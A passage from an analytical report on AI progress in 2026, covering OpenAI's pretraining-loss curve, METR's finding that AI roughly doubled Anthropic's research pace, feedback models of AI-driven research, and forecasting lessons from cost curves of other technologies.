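| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | under 1.15 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |
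| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | about 1 | Unknown |

Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a training loss of around 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread at the company. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could produce a similar rush of results as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

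The last row is a forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss enters that window, but he does not know which, and he suspects nobody may be testing for them yet. On average, a model in the window would be about as uncertain of the next token as of a coin toss. Scaling theory gives no reason to expect anything special at that value.

### Two straight lines

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, plotted the 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a date b:

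L(t) = L_b − 0.022·(t − b) before b

L(t) = L_b − 0.156·(t − b) after b

Here t is the date in years and L_b is the loss where the lines meet. The best-fitting value of b was February 2026. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first, even though the fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. A fall of that size takes 6.8 years at the first rate and a little under one year at the second. A forecaster who extended the first line from the end of 2025, when the loss was about 0.90, would have predicted 0.88 for the end of 2026. That is 0.12 too high, an error equal to more than five years of progress at the first rate. A forecaster who used an S-curve would probably have done worse, since the loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and seemed to be leveling off at its minimum.

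The second line can't continue for long either. From 0.76 it would reach zero in less than five years, and the loss can't be zero on text that isn't perfectly predictable.

METR's estimate of the change is also rough. METR fits four constants (two slopes, a date and a level) to about a dozen points, and the steep part covers only nine months. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

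The first line averages two different periods. It falls by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, depending on when in 2022 it starts. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08, so nearly all of the fall came at the beginning. During that step, the loss fell by 0.08 a year if we date GPT-3.5 to March 2022, as Epoch AI does, or by about 0.28 a year if we date it to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The pace of 2026 lies between these two rates, so OpenAI's loss had probably fallen about this fast before. The loss might be better described as falling fast, staying nearly flat for three years and then falling fast again, rather than as "slow, then fast".

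Part of the steepness in 2026 also came from regaining lost ground. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to models with a higher loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Counting only the record lows gives a gentler break:

| Record | Date | Loss | Average fall per year since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
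| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Model at about 0.76 | by November 2026 | 0.76 | at least 0.067 |

The pace still roughly quadruples, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

### Two years of research arriving together

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that public information already accounts for most of the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply its accumulated research and then use its spare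 computing power in a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it must be true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The timing fits well, since a dozen points are too few to distinguish a break in February from one in March. The explanation also accounts for the flat years, which faster research in 2026 would not explain.

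It makes a prediction too. If OpenAI was only delivering old research late, we can estimate the underlying pace by drawing a single line from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. That line falls by 0.15 in 3.7 years, or 0.041 a year, and the loss should return to roughly that pace once the backlog runs out. The three rates give very different dates for the window that Pachocki expects to matter:

| Rate from November 2026 | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
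|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (before the break) | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| 0.041 a year (average since GPT-4) | spring 2028 | late 2028 |
| 0.156 a year (after the break) | April 2027 | late May 2027 |

These dates start from a loss of 0.76. OpenAI's next internal model may already have a lower loss, which would make all of them earlier. A new model at 0.70 by summer 2027 would be strong evidence against the one-off backlog explanation, while a year with little change would support it.

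However, one large run should produce one large drop in loss, and OpenAI's loss fell over several releases. Don't Worry About the Vase says the improvement began with GPT-5.3 and sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. The overlapping runs that gw proposes can explain this, but they also make the theory harder to distinguish from an ordinary acceleration.

### More compute or better use of it

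OpenAI may also have lowered the loss by using much more compute. It has not published the compute behind each point, so outsiders can't check this directly, but we can roughly estimate how much compute could have contributed from GPT-4.5. Going by OpenAI's naming convention, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower.

Going from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.76 takes a further fall of 0.116. If every tenfold increase in compute still lowered the loss by 0.034, that would require 3.4 more tenfold increases, or about 2,600 times the compute of GPT-4.5. At the industry's usual fivefold annual growth, compute would grow only about 17-fold over those 21 months, enough to lower the loss by about 0.04. On these assumptions, compute accounts for a little over a third of the improvement.

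The calculation uses only one pair of models and rounded values, and it would be misleading if GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently. For instance, OpenAI may have trained it on too little good text, and a later run of the same size could then have reached a much lower loss. But that would itself be an improvement in compute efficiency. Unless OpenAI's runs grew far faster than the rest of the industry's, better methods and data probably caused much of the fall in loss.

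Such improvements could come from people, from AI systems that help them, or from both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives evidence that AI is speeding up research, but at a different company. We can't separate the two sources from the loss values alone, because a better data mixture lowers the loss by the same amount whoever designed it. The shape of the curve is a weak clue. If AI is contributing, its help should grow as the models improve, so the loss should fall progressively faster instead of changing pace once. But a fit with two straight lines always has a single break, even if the real curve bends smoothly, and nine months of data is too little to tell the two shapes apart.

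### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord, who had objected to the axes on OpenAI's o1 charts, also worried that the shape of this curve might be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as unlikely but possible. Three measurement problems could be responsible, and each would distort the curve differently.

The first is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, roughly doubling the vocabulary, and may not have corrected the chart for this. Loss is the total surprise of a text divided by its number of tokens. If a passage of code has a total surprise of 900 and is split into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90. A larger vocabulary might split the same passage into 900 longer tokens, which would raise the loss to 1.00 even though the model predicts the passage equally well.

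The change to GPT-4o's tokeniser could therefore have hidden some progress after GPT-4, but it can't explain a fall two years later. A tokeniser alone could lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 only by splitting the same code into 18% more tokens. That would make every program slower and more expensive to process, so developers have good reason to avoid it.

OpenAI admits that the test set is small, so chance is another possible explanation. If the surprise of single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 (an invented but plausible value), the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02. Tokens in the same file are not independent, which makes the real error larger. But every model was tested on the same files, so an unusually hard file raises all the scores and affects the differences between them less. Chance is very unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14 spread over several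 models, but it could easily distort the line before 2026, where an error of 0.02 equals almost a year of progress.

The content of the test is a more serious concern, because OpenAI measured the loss only on code, and Ord pointed out that developers now emphasize code more in training. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it has learned nothing more about history or chemistry. In their 46-task study, Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that changing the text used to measure loss changed which group of models looked better. Raschka mentions choosing the share of code in the training mixture as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining.

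Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tested whether the choice of text matters. He measured the loss of the base versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection. All the text postdated the models' training data, so they could not have memorised it, and he adjusted the loss for differences between tokenisers. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main results hardly changed with the choice of text.

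This makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve is only about code, but doesn't rule it out. The correlation may be strong mainly because the models differ so much in size, and big models predict everything better than small ones. A company that shifted its training data mixture sharply towards code in a single year could still depart from the pattern. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing the same 13 models' loss on ordinary prose.

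### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR then updated its analysis to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less distinct than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was relatively flat.

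A backlog from OpenAI's two-year pause can explain why OpenAI's curve has the sharper break, but not why Anthropic's curve also steepened, because Anthropic had no such pause. If the change at Anthropic is real, both companies probably benefited from something else as well, such as more compute or better methods.

The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is much more predictable than other code. The same model might have a loss of 0.9 on experimental research programs and 0.5 on repetitive interface code, so the company with the lower loss could have the weaker model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that only the slopes can be compared.

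Differences in tokenization also affect comparisons of how fast companies' losses fall. If one company's tokens are 20% longer and each carries 20% more surprise, its loss per token is 20% higher at every date and falls 20% more each year, even though its models improve exactly as fast. Comparing each company's pace in 2026 with its own earlier pace avoids this problem because the 20% cancels out, but it does not correct for differences in the lowest loss each company could reach. A company whose test code is less predictable has less loss left to remove, and its curve will flatten earlier.

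### Why the capability indices did not bend

If a base model's loss reflects its intelligence, a sudden drop in loss should show up in tests of ability. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in 2026 in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. The mismatch could mean that the fall in loss is partly an artefact, or that it matters less than it appears.

Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed another explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long written reasoning. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The balance between lower loss and this skill has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and scores on both indices reflect the two together because models can write as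 much as is useful.

The index can rise in a straight line even when the loss curve bends sharply. In a hypothetical example, the index rises by 14 points in each of two years. Lower loss contributes 2 points in the first year and 9 in the second, while better use of output contributes 12 and then 5.

The first half of this claim is well supported, since GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal loss but very different scores. Ivanov's results also support it. He predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best models in this group improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so roughly half of their progress came from something other than lower loss.

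The second half has less support. If OpenAI's gains from other sources had continued at their earlier pace while the loss fell several times faster, the index should have accelerated. For it to stay straight, those gains must have slowed at about the right time and by about the right amount. That would be quite a coincidence, although it is easier to believe if OpenAI moved people and compute from reasoning back to pretraining. One could test the hypothesis by giving the same models questions they must answer without written reasoning. Scores on those questions should depend mainly on the base model, so if the hypothesis is right, they should show a break in early 2026.

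### Loss as a yardstick

Pachocki argues that loss is a practical measure because benchmarks stop being useful over time, whereas loss has remained the same kind of measurement for years and, in his view, has been a reliable sign of new abilities. He proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would go below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a specified milestone, such as having a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

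Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to oaoage's summary, he objects to using it as a limit for three reasons. Loss leaves out the gains from RL, as Pachocki had conceded. Developers can alter the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to use more RL, which might be more dangerous.

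Ivanov estimates that progress at fixed loss runs at 52% of the full pace, so a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate comes from openly available models, and he is unsure whether it would apply to the leading companies, especially if such a limit led them to put all their effort into other methods. Loss can also be a misleading measure of capability. In his extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

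People who set a limit also assume they know roughly what lies beyond it. When OpenAI's chart appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. The published record supports him. Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after OpenAI had seen what its models could do, much as researchers found smoother measures of grokking and arithmetic after the jumps. He specified no ability in his forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. For a stronger test, he or others would have to list specific abilities, and the loss at which they expect each one, before OpenAI trains the model.

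Loss can still help with timing, despite Yudkowsky's remark. A developer who knows that every fall of 0.1 has so far brought surprises has reason to test more carefully before the next fall, even without knowing what to look for. But the size of the next surprise may depend on how far the loss is from its floor, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.30, but 44% if it is 0.60.

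## The faster pace at Anthropic and AI's part in AI research

A falling loss curve doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the better training methods behind it. METR investigated this question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

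METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a speedup factor near 1.3 or 3.

### A doubling on Anthropic's own index

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

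| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made almost two years of its former progress in one year. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 may also have lowered the figure, because it raised the industry's pace during the baseline period and made a later doubling harder.

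Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of METR's doubling times are discussed above, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

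METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the figure is 80%, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

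METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Consistent with this, Epoch AI estimates that AI chip sales grew more slowly after 2023, but this industry-wide figure is only weak support because a single company can increase its share of the chips.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that it did so to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

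Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure, the confidence about compute, or METR's finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The hidden evidence may not settle these questions. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

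Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that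 the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) stated that it had met the threshold in its amended S-1, the registration document for its planned share sale. It based this statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on observations of current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

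### When better AI does more research

In most of the curves so far, the input grew for reasons unrelated to the output. A lower loss, for example, did not by itself produce more chips or researchers. If AI does part of the research, better models speed up the search for still better ones, so the rate of progress depends on how capable the models already are.

The effect can be written as a small model. Let A be compute efficiency, or how much performance a given amount of training compute buys, and let E be the total research done so far. Suppose that

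A = E^r

so that every doubling of total research produces r doublings of efficiency. The constant r is the returns parameter. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

While people do the research, E may grow at a steady rate n, and efficiency then grows at r × n. Efficiency grows 30% a year if r is 0.5 and E grows 60% a year, or if r is 1.5 and E grows 20% a year. Both cases give a straight line with the same slope on a logarithmic axis, so a forecaster can't find r by fitting the efficiency curve alone.

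The value of r starts to matter once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If twice the efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research, then dE/dt = c·A for some constant c. Combining this with the first formula gives

dA/dt = r·c·A^(2 − 1/r)

and a growth rate of r·c·A^(1 − 1/r). The exponent 1 − 1/r is negative when r is below 1, zero when r is 1, and positive when r is above 1. In this invented example, the first doubling takes 12 months in every case:

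| Returns parameter r | Months for the first four doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Fading: a straight line on ordinary axes |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Faster than exponential: infinite after 41 months |

Efficiency can't become infinite, so some limit must make the last formula fail before month 41. But the first doubling takes the same time in all three histories, while the fourth takes 23 times as long in the slowest as in the fastest. The 1960 population hyperbola had the same kind of feedback, with people in place of AI systems, and it also failed when the process behind it changed.

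Full automation on fixed hardware is an extreme case. At Anthropic, people still do essential parts of the research, and the company keeps adding chips. With partial automation, progress can speed up without accelerating indefinitely. Suppose total research effort doubles every year, and AI then provides a one-time doubling on top of that. Efficiency at first grows at twice the old rate. After one year it grows at 1.33 times the old rate, and after two years at 1.14 times, because the new effort adds to a growing stock of past research. These ratios are the same for any value of r.

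A doubled pace therefore doesn't show that r is above 1, because a feedback loop that speeds up research once and then fades could also produce it. To tell which is happening, researchers would need to know whether AI's contribution is growing and how quickly new improvements are becoming harder to find.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up

Cotra used METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, whereas METR's baseline began in March 2024.

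Her calculation treats overall capability as effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency. Growth rates of a product add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must therefore more than double its own growth rate to double the total. Let s be the share of the original growth that came from training compute. Efficiency must then grow faster by a factor of

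(2 − s)/(1 − s)

The figure is 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the growth, and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra says reasonable assumptions give about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step concerns research labour. To improve efficiency, researchers need to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relation, a standard formula in economics, with labour and experiment compute about equally important:

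rate of improvement ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If AI raises only the labour term, it must raise it by the square of the desired speed-up. A factor of 2 to 3 in efficiency growth then requires 4 to 9 times the labour. The exponent matters a lot, and Cotra chose it for simplicity. Other values give very different answers:

| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double efficiency growth | Labour needed to triple it |
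|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

Cotra's last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, as in the example where the effect of a single doubling of effort faded. Before AI helped much, hiring and more compute offset this enough to keep progress steady. Since Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. She guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

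She uses "tenfold" to mean that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams lose time to coordination. She thinks that probably no amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same effect.

The figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their speed-up at about twelvefold, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about model use and found little evidence in it about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. People who write code much faster may also overestimate how much faster the whole project moves.

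Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, extra labour can make up for scarce compute without limit, but a stricter model would limit this substitution. One commenter on Thomas Kwa's model of researcher uplift at Anthropic, which others at METR dispute, considers staff who spend half their time on work other than coding. If the two kinds of work must increase together, even instant coding can at most double their output. If experiments limited AI research this strictly, faster researchers would soon be waiting for chips. The doubling that METR attributes mainly to AI suggests that the limit was not yet that tight, if that attribution is right.

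Cotra also worries about compounding, since she considers it a reasonable default that better models will speed up researchers more and more. A naive extrapolation from this reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes that AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty of research, which would put progress on the favourable side of the threshold in the feedback equation. The public evidence doesn't show where that threshold is.

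### Other readings of the break

nostalgebraist proposed that Anthropic simply got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The public ECI shows one break for each company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, with a fairly straight line before and after each break. The best models in the industry did not speed up twice and reach four times the original pace. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, which could explain how it caught up after its own.

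Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 break to AI assistance, because coding agents were too weak at the time. OpenAI's faster pace then lasted about two years, which is a good argument against assuming that Anthropic's faster pace must come from AI just because it has lasted. This also fits METR's view that other factors influenced the start of the acceleration.

However, Anthropic's Sonnet models had improved earlier at nearly equal loss, which suggests that the company was already benefiting from RL by February 2025. The explanation therefore requires a large increase in the scale or quality of Anthropic's RL in late 2025, and outsiders have no direct data on this. METR saw internal RL data and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

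Another possibility is a one-off jump. Anthropic introduced a larger model family, Mythos, above its existing Opus models. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that the only change was a step up with Mythos. A single jump can look like a steeper slope. Suppose that scores rise by 15 points a year, with an extra jump of 10 points halfway through the last year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of 30 points a year, twice the true rate, so it overestimates the following year's rise by 15 points.

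dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data to test this. The writer found that a jump with Mythos matched the scores well, but only if the slope after it was also about 1.6 times as steep as before. The scores of unreleased models thus count against a jump as the whole explanation. They don't exclude a jump as part of it. Epoch AI had found the same combination for reasoning models, which brought a one-off gain and then a steeper trend.

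dprkay's own guess is that the pace had recently doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. New models also take time to affect progress, since researchers must learn to use them and the next training run must finish. A model that arrives in spring can't have caused gains that appeared the previous winter. The error bars are wide enough, dprkay adds, that noise might be hiding a single line or a smooth curve. Among the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned hiring as a major factor, and another favoured a cause other than AI that Anthropic redacted.

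These readings differ much less about the past year than about the next one. The recent slope on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was about 15.

| Explanation | What it predicts for the next year |
|---|---|
| RL gains that arrived late | About 29 points, for as long as RL can keep expanding |
| A one-off jump with a larger model family | About 15 points |
| AI help that stays at its present level | A fall from 29 points towards 15 |
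| AI help that grows faster than research gets harder | More than 29 points |

A combination could give almost any value in between. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could make continued acceleration harder to see.

In September, before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam (2026) accepted in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI already helps to improve AI. But he calculated from the best data then available that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He still expected very rapid progress, and warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

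METR's result is evidence against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, but not necessarily against the calculation. AI can double the pace for a while even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself, as the fading example shows. Naam later pointed to the much shorter task horizons that OpenAI and Google measured in their own research work. He saw the redactions as a further reason for doubt, and called it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the most compelling evidence while announcing such a threshold. One reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but nobody can check this without the withheld evidence.

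### Where better compute efficiency comes from

Whether AI can keep speeding up research depends on what the improvements consist of. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better training text from that of better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text collection. They trained small models on many combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10^19 operations per run.

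They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and calculated how much less compute the newer methods needed to reach the same score. They could not compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, because the models had trained on different data.

| Source of improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times |
| Better models and training methods | 3.7 times |

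The gains from data and from the model recipe were mostly independent. Adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly a doubling each year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of that total on a logarithmic scale.

The runs used only about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the proportions may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones can learn from a bigger, messier collection. Very strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it many times. The experiment also understates the value of changes in model design that make large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips.

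If data is as important as it appears, it supports the feedback argument in one way and weakens it in another. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's remark that many past data improvements were the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different text and comparing the results. This would make data work relatively easy to speed up. But developers can only improve a fixed supply of text so much by filtering it. Pretraining progress would stall if synthetic text can't extend that supply, and Patel and Han did not test whether it can.

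Some methods, including ones studied by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), help more at larger scales, so small experiments can miss their value. Davidson's example is mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the network's parts. In his invented numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who tested it only at the smaller scale might discard it.

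Scale-dependent methods also weaken the case for runaway growth. Developers used past methods in ever larger runs, so part of the measured efficiency gain came from the extra compute. If AI systems sped up research while the stock of chips stayed nearly constant, new methods would not get this boost, so an estimate of r from past data is too high.

Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before compute has grown much. He illustrates it with a company that trains a model on 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 in 2026:

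| Comparison | Operations with 2026 methods | Operations with 2025 methods for equal performance | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the scale of the 2026 model | 3 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^25 | 3.3 times |
| At the scale of the 2025 model | 1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 times |

The second comparison is the right one when compute is fixed. Measured in doublings, its gain is about 24% smaller. That would matter little for an r of 2 or 0.5, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.91 and change the forecast from accelerating growth to fading growth. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the results of running their newest methods at the previous year's scale, which would let outsiders make the correction using real data.

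## Curves borrowed from other technologies, and the forecasts made with them

Outsiders lack the data to tell whether AI-assisted research will keep speeding up or fade, so many forecasters look to older technologies. Some expect steady exponential improvement, as with computer chips, and others expect an S-curve.

### Sixty-two technologies and two laws

The best evidence for regular curves comes from production costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. It tests six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each one to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and measuring the errors.

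Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that cost falls as a power law of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, which implies that people learn by producing. In its general form, Moore's law holds that cost falls exponentially with time, which implies that progress happens regardless of what anyone does.

They forecast about equally well because production itself tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), then eliminating time gives

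cost ∝ x^(−m/g)

With m = 0.10 and g = 0.20, cost falls by about 10% a year and also by 29% with each doubling of cumulative production. The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. If g dropped to 0.10, Moore's law would still predict a fall of about 10% a year, but Wright's law would predict about 5%.

AI forecasters have the same problem, because a curve against compute and a curve against the date can fit the data equally well while training compute grows at a steady rate. The two curves diverged for the loss of OpenAI's models after GPT-4, when pretraining runs mostly stopped growing.

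Agreement between the two laws shouldn't give a forecaster much reassurance, either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and that the two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. When Nagy and colleagues combined the laws in one formula, it fit past data well but made worse forecasts, with large, inconsistent errors.

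Information technologies followed the same kinds of curve as the other technologies in the database, only faster. However, the database includes only products with at least ten years of continuous records and a stable unit, such as a watt of solar capacity. This excludes products that failed early, as well as AI ability, which has no stable unit.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust a forecast of this kind. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

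y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so the forecast after a bad year starts from the new, worse level and continues at the old rate of progress. A line fitted through all the points instead implies a return to the old path.

To forecast τ years ahead, they estimate μ from the last m yearly changes and multiply it by τ. The average squared error, in units of K², is

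((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, so it remains however much history the forecaster has. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that repeats every year. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical shock:

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 33 yearly changes |
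|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

The team checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it. Adding this correlation to the model gave a close match. Some costs changed trend abruptly, but not often or strongly enough to make forecasting useless.

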